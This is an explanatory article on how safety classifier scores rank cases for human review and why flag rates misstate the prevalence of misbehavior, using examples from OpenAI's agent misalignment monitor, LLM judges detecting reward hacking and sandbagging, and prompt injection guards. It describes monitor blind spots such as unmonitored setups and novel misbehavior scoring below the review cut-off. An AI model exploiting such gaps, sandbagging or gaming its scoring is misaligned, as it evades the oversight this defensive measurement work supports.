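# Safety classifier scores: ranking cases for review and estimating how often misbehavior occurs

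## What do a score, a flag rate and a prevalence each measure?

A safety classifier is a program that takes in a message, an image or a log of an AI system's work and returns a score, a number that is higher the more suspect the item looks. Companies that run social platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts. AI developers use them to find users who want help with a crime, model answers that give such help and, more recently, AI agents that do something other than what their users asked. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser, and the log of those steps is its transcript. There is too much material for people to review by hand. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its classifiers process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models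 handle text.

Companies use classifier scores to rank items, so that reviewers with limited time read the most suspect ones first. They also use the scores to estimate how often misbehavior occurs, or leave readers to do so, when they report how many items a system flagged. Ranking and estimating require different properties of a score, and a classifier that ranks items very well can give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

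### From a score to a flag

Developers build classifiers in several ways. OpenAI trained a dedicated model for its moderation service. It takes text and images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm. Anthropic uses Claude models, each fine-tuned or prompted to detect one type of harm. A large language model (LLM) needs only a suitable instruction to act as a safety classifier, even if it answers in words. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave such models a task and another model's solution to it, and asked whether the solution showed misbehavior. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) obtained numbers from LLM judges in two ways, by asking for a confidence from 1 to 10 and by reading the probability that the model assigned to the answer "flag".

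Large systems use several classifiers in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers for the company's internal traffic in order: activation probes (small classifiers that work on a model's internal states), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Each layer can find only what its input shows. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents receives the whole conversation, including the agents' written reasoning and tool outputs. The company's moderation service does not process audio, so a threat in a voice recording gets no score.

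A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for developers, the service flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. Unless OpenAI changed its thresholds between the two examples, each category has its own, and the one for violence is 0.35 or lower. If OpenAI lowered it further, the number of flags would rise even if people uploaded the same content.

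A flag doesn't necessarily mean that content is unacceptable. The film frame falls under the violence category, which covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, but a publisher of film stills may not object to it. Even a model's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing the model declines to do, so OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

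People therefore have to review the cases. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* says that Anthropic staff prioritize and queue human reviews, both to audit the automated systems and to decide edge cases. Customers do the reviewing for OpenAI's monitor on agents that outside users operate. This monitor checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation. OpenAI's developer guide to the system, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag is a reason to check what the agent did, not proof that a user broke the rules or that the agent departed from its instructions. It adds that the monitor can both miss real problems and stop legitimate work. For ordinary users, OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises comparing the findings with what they wanted the agent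 to do, and says they may let the chat continue where the product offers that option.

Counting these flags gives the number of occasions for review. Finding the number of misaligned actions would require knowing the result of each review and how many misaligned actions were not flagged.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 agent transcripts, of which 1,000 contain misbehavior as the company defines it. The classifier flags 90% of those 1,000 and 1% of the rest. Every transcript falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it contains misbehavior and whether the classifier flags it.

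| | True cases | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reading down the columns gives two rates. *Recall* (r) is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Physicians call this sensitivity, and engineers often report one minus recall, the miss rate. The *false positive rate* (f) is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Physicians report one minus this rate as specificity.

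*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are true cases. In the top row, that is 900 of 10,890, or 8.3%. A reviewer who opens flagged transcripts at random will find about eleven harmless ones for each true case. The classifier flags only 1% of harmless transcripts, but there are so many of them that this 1% is about ten times the number of all the true cases.

The table's totals give the flag rate and the prevalence. The *flag rate* (q) is the share of all screened items that the classifier flags, here 10,890 of 1,000,000, or 1.089%. *Prevalence* (θ) is the share of all items that are true cases, here 0.1%. The flag rate is nearly eleven times the prevalence. A company always knows its flag rate, because the software counts the flags. It does not know the bottom row of the table, so it cannot fill in the columns either.

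Tests of classifiers usually report the two column rates, since researchers can measure them on any collection of labeled items, whatever the prevalence. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, ran current LLMs over agent transcripts that human reviewers had labeled. With the false positive rate held at 5%, the best LLMs caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and around 80% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In a test set that is half sandbagging, the sandbagging rates would give a precision of 94%. In the million transcripts above, they would give 800 true flags and 49,950 false ones, a precision of 1.6%. Only the prevalence differs between the two settings, so precision measured on one collection is a poor estimate of precision on another with a different prevalence.

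Lowering the threshold also raises both recall and the false positive rate, so catching more harmful items means wrongly flagging more benign ones. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off across most of the 22 LLMs they tested, and Hu found models at both extremes. One small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of benign items and missed only 8% of harmful ones. Another, OLMo-2-7B, flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Hu had made the test set about half harmful, so these figures imply flag rates of roughly 89% and 28% on the same items. Treating the flag rate as the prevalence would therefore give a large overestimate with the first model and a large underestimate with the second. A short formula given later shows how large this error is in general and what it depends on.

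### Order and calibration are separate qualities

So far, we have used the score only to check whether an item passes the threshold. The score itself can be good in two different ways. It can rank true cases above harmless items, and it can match how often items with that score are true cases, in which case statisticians call it *calibrated*. For example, if a score is calibrated, about 80% of the items that score 0.8 are true cases (Wu and Resnick, 2024, *Calibrate-Extrapolate*).

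Here are two imaginary classifiers applied to five kinds of transcript. Each row stands for a thousand transcripts that are alike.

| Transcripts | Truth | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | misbehavior | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 2 | misbehavior | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Classifier A orders the transcripts perfectly, so a team with time for two rows would read the right ones. But its scores are badly wrong as probabilities. They average 0.92, while 40% of the transcripts are true cases, and the harmless transcripts in row 3 score 0.95. Classifier B is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the transcripts it scores 0.40 are true cases, but it is no better than random selection for choosing which transcripts to review.

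The usual measure of how well a classifier ranks cases is the *area under the ROC curve*. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting half. Classifier A has an area of 1 and classifier B has an area of 0.5, the value expected from random scores. Squaring all of A's scores would leave its area at 1, since squaring numbers between 0 and 1 keeps their order. Because the area depends only on the order of the scores, an uncalibrated score can still serve a review queue, and a high area is not evidence of calibration.

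In real classifiers too, the order of the confidences doesn't reveal overconfidence. Hu studied six general-purpose LLMs that were overconfident and rescaled their confidence with a single fitted number for each model. This shrank the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or the order of the confidences.

Calibration also depends on the population the classifier is used on. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model, a classifier that screens a chatbot's prompts and answers. Its score compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe". They convert this score into a probability by assuming that unsafe and safe texts are equally common, so a text that fits "unsafe" nine times better gets a probability of 90%. Among the million transcripts above, with one true case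 to every 999 harmless ones, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The text's rank in the review queue doesn't change, but the 90% estimate is too high by a factor of about 100.

Users of a commercial classifier often cannot tell whether its scores are calibrated probabilities or only useful for ranking cases. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on a forum for machine learning students, quotes earlier OpenAI documentation as saying that the moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide lacks that sentence and describes the scores as the model's confidence. *OpenAI moderation*, a page of software documentation from Mozilla.ai, calls the same scores calibrated probabilities. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each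 category, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This measures how well the scores rank cases, and the document includes no measure of calibration. It is therefore prudent to use the scores only for ranking.

### A prevalence of what, among what?

Prevalence measures how often misbehavior occurs. Unlike recall and precision, which describe a classifier's performance, it doesn't depend on any classifier. It has a value only once someone has specified a population, a unit, a period and a written definition of what counts as misbehavior.

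Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.93% of YouTube comments on news topics in 2022 were toxic, compared with 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. They counted individual comments and used crowdworkers' judgments to define toxicity. The figures don't apply to comments on cooking videos, and they don't measure what share of YouTube's users write toxic comments.

Prevalence can differ several times over depending on the unit counted. Suppose a chatbot has 20,000 users, who hold 100,000 conversations containing 1,000,000 messages, and 100 of those users send 1,000 rule-breaking messages across 400 conversations. The prevalence is 0.1% of messages, 0.4% of conversations and 0.5% of users, and all three are correct. A public platform could also count views, in which case a post that moderators remove within a minute would add almost nothing to the prevalence. Some misbehavior is visible only when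 many interactions are viewed together. Anthropic, for example, summarizes many interactions together to catch automated influence operations, whose individual messages can look innocent.

Prevalence depends as much on how a true case is defined as on the unit being counted. The seven public test sets that Hu combined include some that label only the user's prompt and one that labels the prompt together with the model's response. A request for a bomb recipe that the model refuses is a true case if the prompt is judged, but may well be harmless if the response is judged.

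Many published numbers lack a denominator. For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals against account bans, 1,700 overturned bans, and 5,005 pieces of content sent to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. None of these counts is a share of conversations or users, and together they aren't enough to calculate one.

The population is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because monitoring rarely covers everything. OpenAI's misalignment monitor does not cover requests through the Chat Completions API, one of the company's two main interfaces for developers. OpenAI's pages differ on how much of the other, the Responses API, is monitored. The help page lists only requests that preserve context in certain ways, while the developer guide also includes the remaining requests, with alerts but no automatic stop. Dividing the monitor's flags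 by the number of all API requests would therefore include requests in the denominator that the monitor does not cover.

Even a small gap in monitoring can matter when misbehavior is rare. According to IT Brief UK, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic lay outside its monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups. In a population of 1,000,000 transcripts, that could be nearly 1,000, about as many as all the true cases in the example above. If agents misbehaved mostly in those setups, a monitor with more than 99.9% coverage could miss half of all misbehavior even if its classifier made no errors.

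## When is an uncalibrated score good enough to order a review queue?

Reviewers usually have time to read only a fixed number of transcripts, k. Suppose every true case they find counts the same. Let p_i be the probability that transcript i is a true case, given what the company's software can observe about it. The expected number of true cases they find is the sum of p_i over the k transcripts they read.

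Reviewers who read k transcripts maximize the expected number of finds, which is the sum of the transcripts' probabilities, by reading the k with the highest probabilities. If a set contains a transcript i and leaves out a transcript j with p_j > p_i, swapping i for j raises the expected number of finds by p_j − p_i. Such a swap is possible unless the set already consists of the top k, with ties broken either way. This holds for every k, so ordering the queue by decreasing probability is best wherever the reviewers stop.

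Researchers who study document search call this the *probability ranking principle*. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a textbook chapter, notes that Maron claimed in 1964 that it was optimal. The principle gives only the best queue obtainable from the available data, so a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may find cases that no ordering based only on the agent's final answers would bring to the top.

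### Why calibration drops out

An uncalibrated score is good enough to order a review queue if it is a strictly increasing function of the probability of misbehavior. If the score is s = g(p), where p is that probability and g is strictly increasing, then g(p_i) > g(p_j) exactly when p_i > p_j, so sorting by score gives the same queue as sorting by probability. For example, if the scores were the squares or logarithms of the probabilities, reviewers would still read the same transcripts in the same order.

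*Calibration for Stratified Classification Models* (2017) proves that ranking items by their odds of being true cases gives the highest possible recall at every false positive rate, and that this ranking remains optimal if the proportion of true cases changes. A classifier trained on data that are half misbehavior can therefore still order traffic in which one transcript in a thousand contains misbehavior, as long as true cases and harmless items each look the same as before. The lower prevalence then divides every item's odds by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

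But the function g must be the same for every item in the queue. If a classifier doubles the odds it should give every German transcript and scores the English ones correctly, its scores are miscalibrated and also out of order. Calibration error alone doesn't show whether the order is wrong too. The 2017 paper adds that nobody achieves the optimal ranking in practice, because models are always somewhat wrong, so the useful question is how close a given score comes to it.

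A score can rank cases very well and still be a very inaccurate probability. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) ran Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier, on 1,050 prompts, half of which were prompt injections (text meant to hijack a model's instructions). The area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking, was 0.968. The calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual share of true cases among items with similar scores, was 0.474. Nearly all the scores were low. A threshold of 0.15 let through all the harmless prompts, but attacks made up 47.8% of what passed, which implies that roughly 480 of the 525 attacks scored below 0.15. With a threshold chosen from labeled examples, the same scores let through 93.1% of the harmless prompts, and attacks made up 13.5% of what passed.

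Scores between 0 and 1 can also rank cases poorly. On the same prompts, Span-01, which is sold with a probability-like output, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.288. A randomly chosen attack scored lower than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about seven times in ten, so reviewers would have done better to review the lowest-scoring prompts first.

The proof above also assumes that the value of one find does not depend on the others. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions, and that the main problem is that it treats each document independently of the rest. The cases themselves can be statistically dependent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when true cases come in clusters. If 500 accounts post the same scam, removing each copy protects different readers, so the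 principle applies. If a team wants to learn in what ways its agents misbehave, a second example of the same misbehavior is worth much less than the first, so the assumption fails.

Repetition of this kind is common. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI staff grouped flagged coding transcripts by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, these groups covered 86.4% of the flagged classifications. A team with groups like these can read a few transcripts from each and spend the rest of its time on the ungrouped transcripts. Confirming misbehavior in one transcript also makes it more likely in the others in its group, so reviewers have reason to re-sort the queue as they go.

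### Measuring the top of the queue

Reviewers read only the top k items, so a measure of the queue should focus on those items. *Precision at k* is the share of the top k that are true cases, and *recall at k* is the share of all true cases that are in the top k. If two classifiers are run on the same traffic with the same k, the one that puts more true cases in the top k scores higher on both measures. Precision at k is easier to obtain because it can be calculated from the reviewers' decisions. Recall at k also requires the total number of true cases, which a company rarely knows outside a labeled test set. The number of review slots limits recall as well. With 1,000 slots and 5,000 true cases, even a perfect queue reaches only 20%.

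The area under the ROC curve measures the whole ranking instead, so it can be high even when the review queue is useless. Suppose again that 1,000 of a million transcripts are true cases and reviewers can read 1,000 transcripts. Classifier C ranks every true case above 99% of the harmless transcripts and below the remaining 1%. Its area is 0.99, but the 9,990 harmless transcripts at the top fill the queue, and reviewers find no true cases. Classifier D puts half of the true cases at the very top and scatters the other half at random. Its area is only 0.75, but reviewers find about 500 true cases.

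The area under the ROC curve is misleading here because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 1. A thousand reviews can include at most a thousand harmless transcripts, which is a false positive rate of 0.1%. Rates up to 0.1% cover only a thousandth of the curve's width, so catching no misbehavior in that range reduces the area by at most 0.001.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, faced this problem at Anthropic while building detectors for prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They considered the full area under the ROC curve unreliable at low false positive rates, and recall at a single false positive rate too noisy. In a test set with 1,000 harmless items, for example, a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on one item. They spaced the false positive rates logarithmically between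 0.1% and 10% and took the area under that part of the curve, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This is a clear improvement, but a team that can review only 1,000 of a million transcripts works at a false positive rate of about 0.1% or lower, so it would have to measure at even lower rates, with many more harmless examples.

The area under the precision-recall curve, which OpenAI reports for its moderation service, is more sensitive than the area under the ROC curve to harmless items ranked near the top. However, its value depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, and it also averages over parts of the queue that reviewers may never reach.

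A score that orders cases well at the top is also enough when the first "reviewer" is a larger AI model. Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier that needs little compute to discard the prompts it scored lowest, and sent the rest to a more compute-intensive one. The compute used is that of the first classifier plus f times that of the second, where f is the share of harmless prompts passed on. With the best first-stage classifiers, this cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. At some settings the pair did slightly better than the second classifier alone, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to the two making different mistakes. The first classifier's score only has to rank dangerous prompts above the cutoff for discarding, so it doesn't need to be a probability.

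### Several classifiers in one queue

Suppose a platform has one classifier for hate speech and another for fraud, each ranking its own items perfectly. Of the items that score 0.9 for hate speech, 10% are true cases, compared with 50% of those that score 0.6 for fraud. If the platform merges the queues by raw score, the hate speech items come first, and reviewers find a fifth as many true cases per review as they would in the fraud items. The two scores are different functions of the probability, so the invariance argument no longer applies. The same can happen when one classifier is applied to several languages, or when two versions run during an upgrade. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021), which models content review at a large social media company, treats calibrating each classifier's predictions as crucial to comparing them.

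By December 2021, Meta had around 15,000 reviewers checking over two million pieces of content a day, according to *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022). Meta had at first given each type of violation its own fixed share of reviewers. Separate queues don't need scores on a common scale, but the fixed shares could not adjust to changes in what people posted. Meta then moved to a single model for all violations, which was better overall but less precise on some types than the specialized models.

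The system that Avadhanula and colleagues built rescales the score from each specialized model. It divides the score's range into bins and fits a separate multiplier for each bin to the severity that reviewers assigned. Each post then gets the highest of its rescaled scores, which predicts severity rather than the probability of a violation. The merged queue therefore needed a common scale with a usable meaning, but that scale did not have to be a probability.

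In an August 2021 test, the new system raised the total value of the content removed by 13% with the same number of reviewers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the gain could be small. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the new one. Because the test compared two whole systems, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the common scale.

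### Severity, cost and doubt

Some true cases matter more than others, so a score that orders cases correctly by probability can still order them wrongly by expected harm. Suppose one transcript has a 0.02 probability of showing an agent leaking a hospital's records, with a severity of 100, and another has a 0.5 probability of showing an agent deleting a scratch file, with a severity of 1. The expected harms (probability times severity) are 2 and 0.5, so reviewers should read the first transcript first. If the classifier returns the squares of the probabilities, the scores keep the same order as the probabilities, but multiplying them by severity gives 0.04 and 0.25, which puts the second transcript first.

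The exchange argument still works when cases are ranked by expected harm instead of probability, but far fewer distortions of the score are harmless. To keep the order correct for all severities, the ratio of any two scores must equal the ratio of the two probabilities, which means every score must be the probability multiplied by the same constant. Scores that are all ten times too high are therefore fine, but scores that are the square or logarithm of the probability can put cases in the wrong order.

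Meta's measure of value multiplies severity by the sum of predicted future views and a constant, which keeps severe posts with few viewers from falling to the bottom of the queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a moderation queue whose ranking also accounts for how long a review will take. This makes sense because a ten-minute review and a one-minute review should be compared by the expected harm each prevents per minute.

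A calibrated probability doesn't establish whether a data leak is a hundred times worse than a lost file. In *Ranking in Principle*, Robertson and Belkin (1978) found that ranking documents by degree of relevance differs in principle from ranking them by probability of relevance. They concluded that neither principle is adequate alone and that no single principle can replace both. Multiplying probability by severity avoids this problem only where someone has the authority to set the severities.

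A company also can't tell from the order alone how many reviewers to hire. If a review costs $2 and finding a true case saves $100, reading on is worthwhile as long as the next transcript has more than a 2% chance of being one. The order doesn't show where the chance falls below 2%, though reviewers' results can show whether it has done so in the part of the queue they have read. If 25 of the last 500 transcripts were true cases, the chance there is about 5% and the team should continue. Beyond that point, the team has to estimate the chance. *QUEST* (Makhijani, 2021) describes a simulation of moderation queues that helped with capacity planning. To predict what another hundred reviewers would find, any such simulation needs an estimate of how many true cases lie at each depth in the queue.

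Automatic actions raise the same problem, but with no reviewer to correct mistakes. Under the decision rule in *Probabilistic Retrieval*, software should act when the odds of a true case exceed the harm of a wrong action divided by the harm of a miss, assuming correct decisions do no harm. If wrongly blocking a user is four times as bad as missing a true case, the software should block at odds above 4 to 1, or a probability above 0.8. If 40% of items scored just above 0.8 are true cases, software that treats the score as a probability will block more innocent users than guilty ones among them.

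Messoudi and Mansar measured how often this goes wrong. They set a budget for the largest acceptable share of true cases among the items that software lets through. They tried six budgets, from 5% to 50%, on 47 combinations of a model and a dataset, with datasets covering moderation, safety and the filtering of search results. The simplest rule lets through every item whose raw score is below the budget. The share of true cases among those items exceeded the budget in 42% of the settings where the rule let anything through, in one setting by 73 percentage points.

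The rule that did best needs labeled examples but no calibration. For each candidate threshold, it counts the labeled true cases that score below it. It accepts the threshold only if a count that low would be unlikely when the true rate is above the budget. The rule exceeded the budget in 7.8% of the settings where it returned a threshold, never by more than 3.5 points. In 129 of 282 settings it returned no threshold, so the software would have had to block everything.

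The number of labels needed grows quickly when misbehavior is rare. At the 10% error level that Messoudi and Mansar chose, certifying a 5% budget takes at least 45 labeled items below the threshold, none of them a true case. By the same formula, a 0.1% budget takes at least 2,302. The labeled items must also come from the same population as the live traffic.

To correct wrong verdicts, some teams first review the items the classifier is least certain about, those with scores nearest 0.5, instead of the most suspect ones. This order is reliable only if a score of 0.5 corresponds to an even chance of misbehavior. Suppose three items have probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the first is the most uncertain. If the classifier's scores are the squares of these probabilities, they are 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. The items still rank in the same order from least to most suspect, but the second is now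 nearest 0.5 and would be reviewed first.

### How well do LLMs order their own mistakes?

Hu's benchmark tests this kind of review. For each model, Hu sent the half of the roughly 1,400 items on which the model was least confident to an imagined reviewer who makes no mistakes, then measured the model's error rate on the rest. Selecting items at random would leave the error rate unchanged, apart from chance variation. Selecting them by confidence lowered it for all six general-purpose models, but by very different amounts.

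| Model | Calibration error | Error rate, no review | Error rate after review of the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same calibration error, but review removed two thirds of Qwen's error rate and less than a quarter of OLMo's. OLMo made many of its mistakes with high confidence. Choosing a model by calibration error would have favored OLMo over Mistral, even though Mistral made half as many mistakes as OLMo after review. Recalibrating each model with a single number would not have helped OLMo, because it doesn't change the order of the confidence scores.

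For all six models, the confidence from 1 to 10 that the model stated in words was better calibrated than its answer probabilities but worse at ordering its errors. Hu measured ordering by the error rate on the items left to the model, averaged over all amounts of review, so lower is better. With answer probabilities, the rate was 0.246 for OLMo and 0.048 for Qwen2.5-32B. With stated confidence, it rose to 0.305 and 0.067, respectively.

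Ties probably explain part of the gap, because a ten-value scale can't rank the many items that share a value. The effect would be larger on a million transcripts. If 20,000 of them receive a 10 and reviewers can read only 1,000, the score narrows the search to those 20,000, but the choice of which 1,000 to read is arbitrary. Asking for a score from 1 to 100 helps only if the model uses the extra values. A team that can read the answer probabilities can use them to break ties.

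The benchmark also shows that merging queues can fail even when all the scores come from one classifier. Hu compared reviewing the least confident half of all items pooled together with reviewing the least confident half of each of the seven test sets. If confidence meant the same thing in every test set, the joint queue would do at least as well, because it can put more reviews where the model is weaker. For OLMo, the joint queue left an error rate of 24.7%, and the separate queues left 19.3%. Giving each test set the same average confidence and spread before merging lowered OLMo's error rate to 20.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4% to 17.6%. This standardization removes differences in confidence that reflect real differences in difficulty along with those that don't, so it does not ensure that the same score means the same thing in every test set.

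These results come from small open models and test sets in which half the items are harmful. They show that how well a classifier is calibrated can differ in practice from how well it ranks cases. They provide little evidence about precision in the top thousand of a million transcripts, where a few hundred harmless items that the classifier confidently scores as harmful could take up much of the queue.

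### A good order with the wrong cut-off

Even when a ranking is reasonable, the choice of cut-off can change how many cases reviewers see, as OpenAI's tests of its monitor for internal coding agents show. The monitor rates the severity of misalignment in each transcript from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read those rated 3 or 4. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labeled as severity 3, and the monitor rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It rated 63 borderline transcripts 3 or higher 69% of the time, and 2 or higher 98.2% of the time.

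The company then tested how the monitor would rate kinds of misbehavior that its instructions didn't describe. Staff labeled each example with its category, removed all or nearly all mention of that category from the instructions, and ran the monitor again. Of the cases that had been severity 3, 95% still received at least a 2, which kept them above everything rated 0 or 1. But fewer than half received a 3, so most fell below the level that people mainly review.

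Lowering the line to 2 would recover most of them, but it would also add every harmless transcript rated 2 to the queue, and the system card doesn't report how many there are. The test may also overstate how well the monitor rates new kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's staff already knew these categories, the model behind the monitor may have learned about similar behavior in training, and one of the remaining categories was a catch-all for misalignment that fits none of the others. A truly new kind of misbehavior could score lower. OpenAI says it is developing more stages that raise cases rated 1 or 2 if they look novel, which amounts to sorting by a second score.

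### Cases that never reach the top

Reviewing only the highest-scoring transcripts becomes a bigger problem over time if the classifier is retrained on them. Suppose agents misbehave in two ways, and the classifier recognizes only the first. Reviewers read the top 1,000 transcripts and confirm 600 cases, all of the first kind. When developers retrain the classifier on the reviewed transcripts, it gets no examples of the second kind. If they also label every unreviewed transcript as harmless, they train the classifier to score the second kind even lower. Precision at 1,000 may then rise from 60% to 80%, and the team will think the classifier is improving even though it still misses the second kind.

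Avadhanula and colleagues explain that this happens because Meta learns the true severity of a post only if a person reviews it. Their system therefore ranks posts by an optimistic estimate of severity, adding a larger margin when a classifier has few reviewed examples. This gets some of the posts flagged by a new or little-used classifier reviewed, and the margin shrinks as reviewers label them. For instance, after the final of the European football championship, people posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly wrote a rule for those emojis in discussions of football, and the system could learn from reviews how reliable the rule was. But somebody had to notice the trend first. The system ranks only posts that at least one classifier has already marked as risky, so the margin can't help it find violations that all of them miss.

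Other signals can bring such cases in. On social platforms, user reports create review jobs alongside the classifiers. For chatbots, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and check whether ChatGPT had caused it. In one case, ChatGPT had written a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the fault showed only when the user complained of losing all their data. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. This signal is useful for finding new kinds of failure but weak for ranking conversations. If 1% of all conversations contain violations, reviewers would still read about fifty conversations with worsening mood to find one violation.

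A team can also fill some review slots at random, so that every transcript has a chance of being reviewed whatever its score. Random slots find few cases when misbehavior is rare. Say 500 of a million daily transcripts contain an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior, and the team fills 50 of its 1,000 daily slots at random. Those 50 slots will find one such case about every 40 days. If one in five of the 50 lowest-ranked transcripts the team would otherwise have reviewed is a true case, it also misses ten familiar cases a day.

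Drawing more heavily from the middle of the ranking makes finding unfamiliar cases more likely. If half of them lie among 20,000 transcripts with middling scores, much as many such cases in OpenAI's test were caught at severity 2, 50 random draws a week from that group would find about four. A few draws should still come from the bottom, because a case that every classifier scores near zero would otherwise never enter the queue. If the team records each transcript's probability of being drawn, the same reviews can later help estimate prevalence.

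## Why is the share flagged not the share that misbehaves?

The flag rate q has two parts: flagged true cases, which are a share r of the prevalence θ, and flagged harmless items, which are a share f of the remaining 1 − θ. Adding the two gives

q = rθ + f(1 − θ)

In the earlier example of a million agent transcripts, where θ is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 1%, the two terms are 0.09% and 0.999%, which add up to a flagged share of 1.089%.

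Subtracting θ from both sides gives the error in treating the flag rate as the prevalence:

q − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − r)θ

The first term on the right is the share of all items that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are missed cases. The flag rate equals the prevalence only when these two shares are equal, which happens at the break-even prevalence, θ = f/(f + 1 − r). For the example, this is 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%. The flag rate overstates the prevalence if fewer than 9.1% of transcripts contain misbehavior and understates it if more do.

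The break-even point depends only on the classifier's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of an LLM that grades another model's answers and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. Its break-even point is 75%, so the raw grades overstate the accuracy of models that are right less often than that and understate the accuracy of models that are right more often.

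Moving the threshold changes r and f, and therefore q, but not θ. The table shows four imaginary thresholds for one classifier on the same million transcripts, 1,000 of which are true cases.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 95% | 3% | 950 | 29,970 | 3.092% |
| As before | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.089% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.04% | 600 | 400 | 0.100% |
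| Very strict | 30% | 0.001% | 300 | 10 | 0.031% |

The flag rate varies a hundredfold across thresholds. The strict threshold happens to give the right prevalence because the 400 wrong flags among its 1,000 equal the 400 true cases it misses. A company could not know that this threshold gives the right prevalence without already knowing the prevalence or both error rates.

The flag rate also changes little when the rate of misbehavior changes. If misbehavior in the example doubled to 0.2% of transcripts, the flag rate would rise by only 8%, from 1.089% to 1.178%.

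### Rare behavior makes the error one-sided

Dividing the error by θ gives it as a fraction of the true prevalence:

(q − θ)/θ = f(1 − θ)/θ − (1 − r)

Relative to the true prevalence θ, missed cases lower the flag rate by at most 1 − r, which is 10% for a classifier with 90% recall. False positives raise it by about f/θ, which grows without limit as the behavior becomes rarer. With r at 90% and f at 1%, the flag rate is almost correct when the prevalence is 10%, almost twice the prevalence at 1%, about eleven times at 0.1% and about a hundred times at 0.01%. When the prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the flag rate only falls from 1.09% to 1.01%.

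Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyze this error for Pinterest, where an LLM labels a daily random sample of content. They consider a policy that 0.1% of views violate and a labeler with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, a tenth of the rate in the example above. The measured prevalence is still about 0.19%, which overstates the true figure by 90%. If recall fell to 50%, the overstatement would shrink to 50%, so a labeler that missed far more violations would give a more accurate total.

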